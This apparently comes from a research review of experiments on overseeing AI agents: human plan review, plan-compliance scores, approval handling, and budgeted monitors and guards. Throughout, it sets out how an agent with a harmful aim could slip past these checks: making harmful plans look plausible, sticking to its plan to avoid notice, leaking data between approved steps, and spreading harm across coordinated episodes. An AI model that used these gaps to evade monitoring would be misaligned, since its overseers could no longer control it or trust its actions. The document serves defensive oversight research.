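Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, but that figure doesn't show whether they reject the right ones. He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) could check this in *Plan-Then-Execute* because they knew that three of the six plans in their study were correct and three contained a mistake. Their analysis covers 248 people, who each worked on six everyday tasks with an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model several generations old. For each task, the agent wrote a plan in numbered steps, then turned each main step into one action in a simulated bank, travel site or other service.

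Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or change each action during execution, some could do both, and some could only watch. All said whether they trusted the plan to give a correct result, and later whether they trusted the execution. The table covers the 127 participants who couldn't edit plans, because they all judged the same plans. The last column gives the results for those who could only watch.

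| Task | Plan | Participants who distrusted the plan | Correct results, agent working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency trades | Flawed: both trades in one step | 16% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed: no step to look up the full card number | 16% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed: last step matches no available action | 6% | 44% |
| Set alarms | Correct | 5% | 95% |
| Book flights | Correct | 14% | 98% |
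| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 19% | 6% |

Overall, these participants distrusted 13% of the flawed plans and 13% of the correct ones. In the earlier notation, $d = f$, so their distrust did not indicate whether a plan was flawed.

Some of the participants' trust was reasonable, because the credit card plan usually produced a correct result despite its flaw. But the currency plan failed every time, and only 16% distrusted it. Slightly more distrusted the plan for the trip to Japan, which was correct but much more complicated.

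He et al. suggest that the flawed plans were plausible. They all had a clear logical structure and covered most of the task's requirements. One participant reported leaving most plans alone because "they looked fine", although a couple had clearly needed changes.

Participants noticed the currency mistake more easily after the agent had carried out the plan. It had made one trade instead of two, and 46% of participants distrusted the execution, about three times as many as had distrusted the plan. If preventing this flaw is worth as much as discovering it later, the break-even rule favours plan audits for it only if they take less than about a third as long as execution audits. Among participants who could only watch, 51% of judgements about plans and 66% of judgements about executions were right. Trusting every plan would have been right 50% of the time, and trusting every execution 54%.

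Letting people edit the plans helped little. Correct results on the currency task rose from zero to between 10% and 13%, because a few participants split the faulty step in two. But participants also made some correct plans worse, and correct results on the alarm task fell from 92% to under 80%. If most of an agent's plans are already good, such edits could lower usefulness overall.

Checking individual actions worked better on the Japan trip task, where the plan was correct but the agent usually chose the wrong itinerary. The share of correct results rose from about 5% to about 22% when participants could intervene during execution. But across all six tasks, 54% of results were correct when participants only watched and 56% when they could edit plans and change actions.

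The experiment gives only a rough idea of how much time and effort plan review takes. Involvement in planning increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration, but He and colleagues don't report how many minutes participants spent on each plan. They paid participants who were involved in both stages for an extra ten minutes, which would work out to less than two minutes per task.

The 13% is not an estimate of how often overseers would detect harmful plans. The participants were not trained reviewers, and they judged whether a plan would work, not whether it would do damage. A step that sends customer records to an outside address might be much easier to spot than a missing lookup. On the other hand, half of these plans were flawed, whereas an overseer might read hundreds of harmless plans before a harmful one. These plans were also plausible by accident, whereas an agent trying to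 get a harmful plan approved would have a reason to make it plausible. The experiment does not show which of these differences matters most, but it gives no support for assuming a detection rate as high as 90%.

### Scoring how closely agents follow a plan

In the same experiment, the agent had a fully correct plan in 717 episodes but carried it out wrongly in 235 of them, about a third. Plan reviewers could not have seen the two main kinds of mistake, each of which accounted for nearly half of these failures: a wrong detail in an action, such as the wrong itinerary, and an action that the agent failed to specify properly.

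In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) measured the plan-execution gap on a larger scale, in 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model fix reported bugs in real software. They tested four models: GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small. The agents were given a plan in their instructions and didn't write their own. The standard plan had four phases: navigate the code to find the bug, reproduce it with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch.

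The study compared eight settings. One used the standard plan and one used no plan. Five others each made one change to the standard plan: removing the reproduction phase, removing validation, running existing tests at the start and end, adding a closing summary, or moving the patch before reproduction. The last repeated the standard plan to the agent every five steps.

Liu and colleagues give each run a compliance score with three parts:

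- Coverage is the share of the plan's phases that appear in the run.
- Order is the largest number of phases that first appear in the planned order, divided by the number of phases in the plan.
- Fidelity is the number of phases in the plan, divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the run together. It falls when the agent does kinds of work the plan doesn't mention.

The score is the geometric mean of the three:

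$$(\text{coverage} \times \text{order} \times \text{fidelity})^{1/3}.$$

For example, one agent that failed to fix its bug tried to reproduce it in steps 1 to 4, navigated the code in steps 5 to 7, made its first patch in step 8 and began validation in step 10. All four phases appear and nothing else does, so coverage and fidelity are both 1. Listed in the plan's order, the phases first appear at steps 5, 1, 8 and 10. The longest increasing subsequence contains three of those four numbers (for instance 1, 8, 10), so order is 3/4. The score is $(1 \times 0.75 \times 1)^{1/3} = 0.91$. Another agent, which also failed to fix its bug, went straight from navigation to a patch and then stopped. Its coverage and order are both 0.5, and its score is 0.63.

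The models departed from the plan in different ways. The table gives average scores for runs that fixed the bug, in the setting with reminders.

| Model | Coverage | Order | Fidelity | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

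Devstral-small did almost everything in the plan but added other work, while the two DeepSeek models added almost nothing but skipped phases. All four models fixed more bugs when reminded of the plan than when given the standard plan alone, so repeating an approved plan to an agent may be a low-effort way to narrow the gap between the plan and its execution.

A high score can reflect habit as well as obedience to the plan. Without any plan, Devstral-small still worked through the four standard phases in most runs. When the instructions put the patch before reproduction, it usually still reproduced the bug first, and its order score was 0.75. If a reviewer amends a plan before approving it, the agent may therefore be least likely to follow the parts that differ from its usual way of working. This is a guess, because Liu and colleagues did not test amendments by reviewers.

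Changing a plan can also stop an agent from working properly. When the plan omitted reproduction, DeepSeek-R1 produced badly formed commands in 349 cases, and many of its runs ended early. An incomplete plan was generally worse than no plan.

On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of bugs, compliance fell by an average of 13%. The paper doesn't specify whether this means percent or percentage points, and the comparison uses only 31 bugs, which at least one model had fixed with the standard plan. Agents often went back and forth between navigating and patching without reaching validation. If this holds more widely, the gap between plan and execution is larger on difficult tasks, where mistakes are presumably also more common.

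Outcomes varied even when the model, plan and bug stayed the same. Liu and colleagues ran the standard plan three times on each of the 497 bugs in their main test set. GPT-5 mini had the same outcome all three times for 401 bugs, while DeepSeek-R1 did for only 287. A reviewer who approves a plan is therefore approving a range of possible executions, some of which may fail even if the plan is good.

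### Why a compliance score does not measure safety

The same formula can score the database migration, which had a six-step plan. Suppose each step counts as a phase and any extra kind of work counts as one more phase.

| What the agent does | Coverage | Order | Fidelity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows all six steps, but copies wrong values into customer records | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Follows all six steps and sends a copy of the records to an outside address | 1 | 1 | 6/7 | 0.95 |
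| Follows all six steps and makes a backup first | 1 | 1 | 6/7 | 0.95 |
| Skips the correction step because no records differ | 5/6 | 5/6 | 1 | 0.89 |

The agent that ruins the records gets a perfect score, and an agent that did nothing wrong gets the lowest, because the formula scores a leak the same as a backup. Counting deviations from the approved plan wouldn't solve this, since one leak can matter more than fifty harmless deviations.

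In real runs, agents also deviate from plans in helpful ways. GPT-5 mini tended to skip reproducing easy bugs, where the report already contained enough information to find the problem. Its unsuccessful runs followed the plan slightly more closely than its successful ones, though that difference could be due to chance. With a plan, some agents failed to fix bugs that they fixed without one, because the plan led them to write a faulty test and keep trying to pass it. Liu and colleagues conclude that strict compliance is neither necessary nor always beneficial.

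To measure safety, evaluators would have to judge the effects of each deviation and also check compliant runs for harm. The earlier formula for plan review also needs $s$, the share of harmful executions whose plans show the harm. Evaluators can't estimate $s$ from compliance scores, because none of these agents was trying to do harm. An agent with a harmful aim might follow its plan more closely than an honest one, since deviations attract attention.

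### Plans that agents write for themselves

An agent might stick more closely to a plan it wrote than to one in its instructions. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models write a plan for each task and then do the task one action at a time. The models could see the plan as they worked, but nothing enforced it. The tasks came from four benchmarks covering simulated household chores (ALFWorld), web tasks (Mind2Web and WebArena) and software bugs (SWE-bench Verified).

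A program then checked whether every step it could score appeared in the run in the declared order, allowing extra actions between steps. The table shows the share of runs that passed, from the lowest of the three models to the highest.

| Benchmark | All plans | Plans of 4–5 steps | Plans of 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 22–27% | 37–50% | 0–1% |
| Mind2Web | 28–45% | 25–39% | 9–13% |
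| SWE-bench Verified | 12–25% | 13–26% | 6–21% |
| WebArena | 42–68% | 59–69% | 18–52% |

The paper's summary gives a range of 22–45% for the first three benchmarks, but this excludes the lowest result, 12% for Gemma-4-26B on SWE-bench Verified. The WebArena range in the paper's text is also higher and narrower than the one in its table.

Longer plans would fail this check more often even if agents were equally reliable at every step. Doubling the number of steps would roughly square the share of runs that pass. On Mind2Web, DeepSeek-V4 passed on 39% of its short plans, so it would be expected to pass on about 15% of plans twice as long, and the actual figure was 10%. The drop was much steeper on the household tasks. Gemma-4-26B kept to 50% of its short plans, so about 25% of the longer ones would be expected to pass, but none did. Some groups of long plans are small, so the exact figures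 are uncertain.

The check itself is also uncertain. On 100 household runs, the program agreed only weakly with two people who judged whether the agent had kept to its plan (kappas of 0.31 and 0.34, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The two people agreed with each other hardly any better, at 0.35. Liu and colleagues measured agreement of 0.99 when people and a program sorted single actions into phases, so labeling what an agent is doing at one moment seems much easier than deciding whether a whole run matches a written plan. Auditors who compare executions with approved plans may therefore disagree often, and a company should measure how often before relying on their verdicts.

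Good plans did not reliably lead to success either. Oota and colleagues had a language model grade plans for the household tasks from 0 to 3. The correlation between a plan's grade and whether the agent finished the task never exceeded 0.18 in either direction, so the grades explained at most about 3% of the variation in success. Most plans got high grades, which left less room for a correlation. Still, an automated judge of plan quality would have been little help in predicting which of these tasks would fail.

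In another condition, a program held the agent to the structure of its plan by handing out the steps or sub-goals in order. DeepSeek-V4 finished 48% of the household tasks when left to follow the plan itself and 84% when the program assigned the sub-goals. With assigned sub-goals, it completed every part of the plan in only 37% of tasks, so in at least 47% it succeeded without completing the plan.

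This kind of enforcement makes a plan more informative to a reviewer because the program determines which step comes next, though the agent decides how to carry it out. In the migration, a program could ensure that copying comes before comparison, but the agent would still choose the copying commands.

None of the agents in this study had a harmful aim, and the check was not designed to find one. It ignores extra actions, so an agent that carried out all its declared steps and leaked the customer records between two of them would pass. A low pass rate is good evidence that plans poorly predict what honest agents do, but it doesn't measure how many attacks a plan reviewer would miss.

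### Whether agents respect approvals and rejections

When a person decides on a specific action, the gap can run in either direction: the agent may do something the person rejected, or fail to do something the person approved. Deng and colleagues define one obligation for each. *Refusal safety* means that no effect forbidden by the latest decision occurs after that decision. *Bounded authorization completeness* is their name for the earlier requirement that the agent finish approved work within a fixed number of turns, $H$. If $A$ is the set of actions that are still possible and validly approved, the score for an episode is

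$$F_H = \prod_{a \in A} \mathbf{1}\{a \text{ complete within } H \text{ turns}\},$$

which is 1 if the agent finishes everything in $A$ and 0 if it leaves anything out.

The main test used customer service tasks for an online shop, such as cancelling orders, exchanging items and changing addresses. Each model ran each of 100 cases twice, once with an approval and once with a rejection. The agent had 10 or 18 turns. The table includes two hypothetical agents for comparison.

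| Agent | Approved cases completed | Rejected effects that occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Never acts | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Does everything proposed | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 96 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 97 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

As with the monitor that halts every agent, perfect refusal safety means little by itself.

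In most of the seven unfinished cases, the model asked again about something the person had already approved, though one of these requests, about the price of an exchange, was justified. In another case, it confused the address on a customer's profile with the address on an order. The completion rate was similar, at 97.9%, in a further 3,300 episodes with approvals.

No rejected effect occurred, but each model's true rate could be as high as 3.7%. The three models faced the same 100 cases, so the 1% bound for 300 independent episodes doesn't apply.

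Deng and colleagues also put the models under pressure, for example by making a shipment urgent or leaving an older, broader approval in the conversation. In 72 episodes with a rejection, the models never carried out the forbidden action and finished the other work they were allowed to do.

These results are encouraging for honest agents with clear instructions, but the pressure came from the situation, and no model had an aim of its own that conflicted with the decision. The approvals also named exact orders, items and payments, so they were far narrower than permission to write to a database for four hours. Refusal safety covers only effects that somebody has rejected, so an agent that meant harm could respect every rejection, complete every approval and still do damage that nobody had thought to forbid.

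### When the surrounding software loses a decision

Even when a model responds correctly to a decision, the software around it can then mishandle that decision. To test this, Deng and colleagues saved actions that models had proposed and ran them through several frameworks, the programs that manage an agent's tools, pauses and approvals. Because the proposed actions were fixed, any loss had to come from the framework.

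In a test of CrewAI, 336 of 672 approved effects never happened. The framework paused for a person's decision and recorded the approval, but after certain kinds of pause it didn't put the approved step back in the queue. All 672 rejections took effect. After a repair to the scheduling code, all 672 approvals did too. The 50% loss rate depends on the mix of situations in the test, which repeated 42 proposals in many combinations, so it doesn't estimate how often companies lose approvals.

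Google's Agent Development Kit had a narrower fault. In all three tasks tested, when a person approved two cancellations in one reply, only one went through. Both went through when the person approved them in separate replies.

Lost approvals mainly reduce usefulness, but they can also be dangerous. If the lost approval was to withdraw an agent's grant or cancel a payment, the company has a record that somebody dealt with the problem even though it continues.

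Approvals can also go out of date. In tests with the framework Agno, a person approved a bank transfer on condition that a reserve stayed in the account. Another payment then used part of the reserve, and the transfer went ahead anyway in all four approved cases for each model. In a related test, the person withdrew one transfer and approved a different one, but the framework carried out the first transfer before it processed the change. The main test produced no forbidden effects, but that result therefore doesn't extend to agents whose approvals can change while they are paused. Plans and standing grants are more exposed to this problem than approvals of single actions, because more time passes between the review and the last action it covers.

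The final test used the public n8n workflows mentioned earlier. In 4 of the 59 workflows that allowed a fair comparison, the protected action went ahead after a person pressed Reject. Three never checked which button the person had pressed before sending a customer a reply, queuing a video or publishing a social media post. The fourth checked, but wrote the status "Approved" in the branch for rejected requests. An inspection that only checked for an approval step would have passed all four.

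Four out of 59 is 6.8%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 16%. Deng and colleagues chose the workflows because their approval steps were easy to interpret, and they warn that their tests don't estimate how common such faults are in use. The content was also fixed in advance, so these failures involved no decision by a model. A company can look for the same faults by rejecting a harmless test action in each workflow and checking what happens. That takes one audit per workflow, repeated when the workflow changes, instead of one per episode.

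## Experiments on automated checks with a limited budget

People in the planning experiment could not tell flawed plans from correct ones, and agents often strayed from their plans. A company may therefore want a program that monitors an agent as it acts, and either stops it if it looks dangerous or sends selected actions to a more expensive check. Researchers tested several such programs in 2026. Most of the tests were on actions, so their results don't apply directly to plans.

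### Stopping an agent at a limit on harm

Yu and colleagues built G-CARB, a guard that decides when an agent should stop and hand over to a person. It records whether any of five kinds of harmful event, such as a leak of private data or a harmful payment, has occurred so far in the episode. The episode's loss is 1 if any has occurred and 0 otherwise.

Before each action, a simple program adds up fixed weights for warning signs to give the action a score between 0 and 1. In the migration, an upload to an outside address would score 0.37. If the upload contained customer records that the agent had read earlier, it would score 0.99. The guard stops the agent before the first action that scores above a threshold.

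To choose the threshold, the company takes $n$ past episodes that ran without a guard. It replays each one with every candidate threshold $\lambda$ and notes the loss $L_i(\lambda)$ up to the point where the guard would have stopped the agent. It then picks the highest threshold for which

$$\frac{1 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(\lambda)}{n+1} \le \alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the largest share of harmful episodes it will accept. Suppose it has 99 past episodes and sets $\alpha$ at 5%.

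| Threshold | Past episodes with harm before the stop | Value of the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 1% |
| 0.4 | 2 | 3% |
| 0.6 | 4 | 5% |
| 0.8 | 7 | 8% |
| 1.0 (never stop) | 13 | 14% |

The company would choose 0.6. The extra 1 in the formula counts the next episode as harmful before it happens, so with 99 past episodes, no threshold can meet a limit below 1%, even if none of them was harmful.

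This is an application of conformal risk control, a general statistical method. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) proved that the method keeps the expected loss on the next case at or below $\alpha$. The proof treats the 99 past episodes and the next one as a set of 100. The company's rule never picks a threshold above the highest one at which no more than five of the 100 suffer harm, because it counts the next episode as harmed in advance. If the episodes are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 is equally likely, the next episode is no more likely than any other to be one of those five. Its chance of harm is therefore at most 5%.

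The proof also requires that raising the threshold never reduces the loss. G-CARB meets this condition because it still counts harm that the agent later repairs. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition, the expected loss can come close to its maximum whatever limit the user sets.

The guarantee holds only on average, over possible sets of past episodes as well as over the next episode. In one test by Angelopoulos and colleagues, a program marked growths in medical images, with a limit of 10% on the share of each growth it missed. Over 1,000 random divisions of the data, the missed share averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results were roughly normally distributed, the program exceeded its limit in about 45% of the divisions.

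### A guard that kept its limit and prevented nothing

Yu and colleagues tested their guard on AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an agent does an ordinary task while its tools' results may contain planted instructions. They recorded 984 episodes for each of two small language models, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen3-14B. They repeatedly split the episodes at random, using 492 to set the threshold and 492 to test it.

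For comparison, they built a second guard that used the same rule to limit the rate of harm per action.

| Model and limit | Harm per action, second guard | Episodes with harm, second guard | Episodes with harm, no guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 5% | 2.7% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 10% | 2.7% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3, 5% | 3.4% | 15.4% | 22.5% |
| Qwen3, 10% | 4.4% | 22.5% | 22.5% |

The second guard always kept within its limit of 10% harm per action, but in three of the four settings, the share of episodes with harm was the same as with no guard. Harmless actions lowered the per-action rate so much that even the unguarded agents were well below the limit. The comparison with G-CARB is imperfect because this guard also saw only the proposed action, while G-CARB could use the history. But seeing the history could not have made the limit any stricter.

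Researchers have proposed limits of this kind for real use. In *CORA*, Feng, Du and colleagues (2026) calibrated a guard for agents that operate mobile phones, using a formula that limits the share of *proposed* actions that are both harmful and carried out. If the limit is 1% and the guard lets a fifth of proposed actions run, up to 5% of the actions that run could be harmful.

On 150 phone tasks designed to involve harm, the agent handled 80% correctly with the guard and 44% without it. Its harm rate per action was 4.4% with the guard and 3.6% without it, so that measure alone would suggest that the guard made the agent slightly more dangerous.

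### How much useful work the guard stopped

G-CARB's main innovation is choosing which earlier records the scoring program receives. Suppose an agent reads a customer record early in the migration and later uploads an unrelated public document. If the program receives the full history, the customer record raises the upload's score from 0.37 to 0.63, enough to block the upload at a threshold of 0.6. G-CARB omits the record because nothing connects it to the upload, so the agent can continue.

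At limits of 5% and 10%, G-CARB gave the scoring program less than half of the earlier records. For Qwen2.5 at the 5% limit, this raised the share of tasks completed by 10 percentage points over using the full history. But the same number of randomly chosen records did about as well. The gain apparently came from giving the program fewer records, since in this design almost any record of private data raises the score. The table gives the results with random records, and G-CARB's rates of harm at the 5% limit matched these to the precision reported.

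| Model and limit | Episodes with harm | Episodes stopped | Tasks completed without a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 5% | 3.5% | 51.5% | 16.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 10% | 7.7% | 33.2% | 26.1% |
| Qwen3, 5% | 4.1% | 99.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3, 10% | 8.5% | 53.5% | 10.7% |

All four rates of harm are within their limits, but the guard also prevents much useful work. Without a guard, Qwen2.5 completed 43.6% of its tasks. At the 5% limit, the guard stopped 51.5% of episodes although only 13.3% would have become harmful, so it must have stopped at least 44% of the harmless ones. In a small live check at the same limit, G-CARB stopped 7 of 16 episodes that contained no attack.

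A company could also meet the limit by cancelling episodes at random. If it let a random 26% run, harm would fall to the same 3.5%, and Qwen2.5 would complete 11.5% of its tasks, compared with 16.8% with the guard. Letting a random 58% run would match the 7.7% harm in the second row and complete 25.2% of tasks, compared with 26.1% with the guard. Conformal risk control guarantees the limit however poor the scores are, but a guard needs good scores to preserve useful work, and at the looser limit these scores were only slightly better than chance.

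Selecting the right records helped in tests that Yu and colleagues built for the purpose, which contained 80 leaks and 240 similar but harmless runs. All the guards stopped every leak. G-CARB stopped none of the harmless runs, while the guard with full history stopped a third of them and the one with random records stopped two thirds. The advantage did not appear on AgentDojo, so it is unclear whether real work resembles these tests.

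### When episodes are not exchangeable

The guarantee holds however actions within an episode depend on one another. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026), which applies the same method to agents that use tools, likewise requires exchangeability only between complete runs.

Coordinated episodes violate this assumption. In the campaign against the customer database, an agent might alter records in the tenth migration because the first nine went unnoticed, so the order of the episodes matters. The campaign might also begin after the company has set its threshold, so the past episodes would contain nothing like it. In either case, the company would have no reason to expect the stated 5% limit to hold.

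The company can sometimes restore the guarantee by treating each campaign, rather than each episode, as one case. If it had 490 past episodes in 49 campaigns of ten, it would count 49 cases and record whether each campaign did harm. The lowest limit it could meet would rise from 0.2% to 2%. It would also need to know which episodes belonged to the same campaign, and the campaigns would have to be exchangeable.

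The opposite mistake is to count parts of an episode as separate cases. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) describes a guard with a separate limit for each type of field in a tool call, such as a recipient or an amount. The paper acknowledges that fields from the same episode may be correlated, in which case their number overstates the evidence.

In one test, Yu and colleagues reduced the evidence available to the guard by removing the information that connected earlier reads to later messages, while keeping the threshold fixed. Harm returned to the level seen without a guard, although a recalibrated guard might have stopped more agents.

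### Placing audits among cooperating agents

G-CARB can score every action because its scores don't require a language model. If each review requires a call to a language model, the company may have to ration calls.

*BRA-Audit* describes a way to ration automated checks among agents that work in rounds and pass results to one another. Before each round, a program traces which outputs fed into which others to choose where to audit next. Each output's weight is the number of rounds since the agent that produced it was last audited, multiplied by the number of outputs it could affect, including itself. The program repeatedly picks the audit point that removes the most unchecked weight from later work, until it has used up its audit calls. In the final round, it always includes the final result.

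Suppose four agents handle the migration in a chain. A lists the tables, B copies the records, C compares them and D writes the report. If all four had an audit in the last round, their weights are 4, 3, 2 and 1. An audit at B covers the weights of A and B, which add up to 7, and protects two later outputs, so it removes $7 \times 2 = 14$.

| Audit point | All agents audited last round | C last audited five rounds ago |
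|---|---|---|
| A | $4 \times 3 = 12$ | $4 \times 3 = 12$ |
| B | $7 \times 2 = 14$ | $7 \times 2 = 14$ |
| C | $9 \times 1 = 9$ | $17 \times 1 = 17$ |
| D | 0 | 0 |

The program would audit B in the first case and C in the second. The auditor reads everything since the previous audit point, so an audit at C can also expose a mistake by A. If the auditor finds a problem, the system undoes the affected work and repeats it.

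The main test used AgentsNet, a set of coordination puzzles for groups of agents. One agent in five had instructions to make the group fail. The researchers measured resource use in tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write.

| Condition | Score | Tokens per run (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.816 | 26.7 |
| Attack, no auditing | 0.441 | 39.5 |
| GuardAgent | 0.574 | 42.8 |
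| AuditAgent | 0.714 | 48.4 |
| BRA-Audit | 0.821 | 54.5 |
| TrinityGuard | 0.763 | 55.0 |
| PeerGuard | 0.836 | 65.8 |
| Multi-agent debate | 0.866 | 76.1 |

BRA-Audit restored the score to the level it had without an attack. Including the agents' own work, it used 17% fewer tokens than PeerGuard, in which agents check one another every round. BRA-Audit added 15,000 tokens to the attacked run, 43% fewer than the 26,300 PeerGuard added.

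The scores measure how well the group did its task, not the share of attacks that auditors caught. Debate between agents raised the score well above what the group achieved without an attack, presumably because debate also corrected ordinary mistakes. Part of BRA-Audit's improvement may also come from correcting such mistakes.

Auditing at random points gave most of the benefit, and choosing the points added less. On a set of reasoning questions, accuracy under attack was 39% without audits, 82% with audits at random points and 86% with the same number of audits at chosen points. On a research task, the scores under the same three conditions were 0.377, 0.821 and 0.902.

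More audits also had diminishing returns. Auditing 40% of the possible points on the reasoning questions gave 86% accuracy, and auditing all of them gave 89%. Full auditing used 38% more tokens in total, even though there was less work to undo and repeat. It also raised the false alarm rate on harmless runs from 4.7% to 12%. On the research task, full auditing scored slightly lower than auditing 40%.

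### Letting rules choose which actions to audit

Zhang and colleagues instead decided when to audit based on what an agent was about to do. In their two-stage system, fixed rules flag suspicious actions, such as sending data out after reading something sensitive, and a language model audits those actions before they run. The same model had revised the rules and the auditor's instructions over five rounds, using a score that rewarded detection and penalised false alarms and token use.

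They tested the system on recordings of 149 runs of workplace tasks, 81 of which ended in harm.

| | Audit every action | Audit selected actions |
|---|---|---|
| Audits per run | 8.15 | 2.33 |
| Tokens per run | 47,800 | 14,600 |
| Harmful runs detected | 81.5% | 72.8% |
| Harmless runs flagged | 11.8% | 5.9% |

If tokens are limited, auditing selected actions in every run is better than auditing every action in some runs. A company with 14,600 tokens per run could audit every action in only about 31% of runs, which would detect 25% of the harmful runs. Selecting actions in every run detected nearly three times as many.

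The full audit caught ten harmful runs that the selective audit missed. In five of them the rules skipped the decisive action, and in the other five the auditor examined it but judged it too mildly. The selective audit also caught three runs that the full audit missed.

The detection rates call for some caution because the researchers counted refusals as detections. The auditor was a commercial model whose provider sometimes refused to process recordings with harmful content. Of the selective system's 59 detections, 14 rested only on a refusal. Without refusals, its detection rate would be at least 55.6%, and the full audit's would be at least 64.2%. Treating a refusal as a flag may be sensible, but it depends on the provider's filter, which the company doesn't control.

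Detection also fell on new material. The selective system caught 95% of harmful runs in the set used to revise the rules, 78% in a second set that shared many of the same tasks, and 72.8% in the test set of unseen tasks. The false-alarm rates for these sets were 7.5%, 24.2% and 5.9%, respectively. Results from the first set alone would therefore have greatly overstated detection, and no single set gave a reliable false-alarm rate.

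These are detection rates, and prevention rates could be lower. The system flags a run after one "malicious" verdict or three "suspicious" ones, and in the second case the agent has already taken the first two suspicious actions. The recordings also can't show what an agent would have done next if the auditor had blocked it.

### Pooling evidence across sessions

All of these systems start afresh with each episode, so they can miss a campaign whose parts look harmless separately. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, tested a program that keeps evidence about each user across sessions. Experts first list the components that each kind of misuse would need. After every session, a language model reads the agent's outputs and records any of these components they contain. The program flags a user who has obtained from the agents a large enough share of the components for any one kind of misuse.

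They compared it with a detector that judges each session separately and another that selects the 20 most suspicious messages from a user's whole history. The test had 336 cases. The reported percentages are consistent with half of these (168) being harmful, and the counts in the second column assume this.

| Detector | Harmful cases caught | Share caught | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 75 | 44.6% | 61.0% |
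| 20 most suspicious messages | 121 | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | 126 | 75.0% | 84.0% |

Pooling evidence made a large difference, but the method of pooling mattered little, since the two pooled detectors differed by only five cases. Magnet's advantage was clearer in a separate test on histories padded with many repeated messages. With the heaviest padding, Magnet caught 66% of harmful cases and the other pooled detector caught 43%.

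Repeated messages have little effect on Magnet because it counts each component only once. For the same reason, it would be poor at detecting forty altered customer records in each of ten migrations, where the number of alterations matters. The statistical tests that add up small losses suit that case better.

The list also never gets shorter, so false alarms could build up among long-standing users. Suppose a kind of misuse has three components, and each appears in 1% of harmless sessions. If the components occur independently, an innocent user has a 25% chance of having all three after 100 sessions and a 98% chance after 500. Isak and Dressman found that adding harmless sessions to attackers' histories hardly affected the results, but that doesn't test long innocent histories. A company could let old entries expire, although that would also help a patient attacker.

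### What each budget counts

The word "budget" has different meanings in these experiments.

| System | What it limits or tries to reduce | Main cost left out |
|---|---|---|
| G-CARB | Share of episodes with recorded harm | People's time after each stop |
| BRA-Audit | Number of auditor calls per round | Length of each call and repeated work |
| Two-stage auditor | Tokens, weighed against detection errors | Time to investigate flags |
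| Magnet | No fixed limit; one reading per session | Time to investigate flagged users |

G-CARB's "risk budget" is a limit on harm, so a stricter limit usually requires more review. At its 5% limit, the guard with random records would stop about 515 of 1,000 episodes. If a person needed 6 minutes per stop, handling them would take about 51 of the 100 hours in the earlier audit budget.

A company can also guarantee a limit on calls. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) runs a lightweight classifier on every input and sends some inputs to a more capable model. At a chosen confidence level, the method guarantees either a limit on the share of inputs sent or a minimum accuracy, then optimizes the other. Some calls made the result worse because the more capable model replaced the classifier's correct judgement with a wrong one, so using the whole budget can reduce safety.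 The experiments used single inputs, where correlation within episodes doesn't arise.

The number of calls is a poor measure of compute if the calls vary in length. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that the number of tokens a monitor reads grows with the square of the number of messages if it rereads the whole history each time. With 400 actions of 100 tokens each, reading every action once takes 40,000 tokens, while rereading the history before every action takes about 8 million. A reviewer who reads a plan once avoids this growth.

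Even so, automated review can cost far less than people's time. *StepShield* (2026) prices one check by a small language model at $0.0003, and fixed rules settled 74% of the steps in its test without a model check. At that rate, checking all 400 actions in each of 1,000 migrations would cost $120, or about $31 if the rules settled the same share. Checks that involve long histories or more capable models would cost more.

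Investigating false alarms may take up the larger share of the audit budget. If each investigation takes an hour, false alarms from 1,000 harmless episodes would take 118 hours to investigate under Zhang and colleagues' full audit and 59 under their selective audit, so only the selective audit would fit within 100 hours. These estimates are based on 8 and 4 flagged runs out of 68, respectively, so the true difference could be much smaller.

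### Which results carry over to plan review

Conformal risk control applies most directly to plan inspection. A company could score plans instead of actions, reject those above a threshold, and count the harm from running the approved plans as the loss. Approving more plans can only add harm, so the loss never decreases as the threshold rises, which the method requires. The company would need past episodes in which every plan ran, including the suspicious ones. Each standing grant counts as one case, so a 5% limit requires at least 19 past grants, even if none of them led to harm.

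The guarantee would not make plans more informative. Yu and colleagues prove that if harmful and harmless episodes look the same to a guard, and a share $p$ of them are harmful, keeping harm to $\alpha$ means stopping at least

$$1 - \frac{\alpha}{p}$$

of the harmless ones. If 10% of episodes with harmless-looking plans are in fact harmful, a 5% limit would require the company to reject half of all the harmless plans. This is the price of preventing execution-only attacks by plan review alone.

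The rules in the two-stage system depend on details that plans usually omit. Two of the actions the rules skipped were browser clicks that the recordings identified only by number, so the rules could not check what the agent had clicked. A plan to "copy the customer records across" also lacks the details the rules need. The 72.8% therefore doesn't indicate how well similar rules would work on plans.

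BRA-Audit's method could work better with plans, because a plan may show which agents will depend on which results before any agent starts. A company could use this information to choose which handoffs to review, though nobody has tested this approach.

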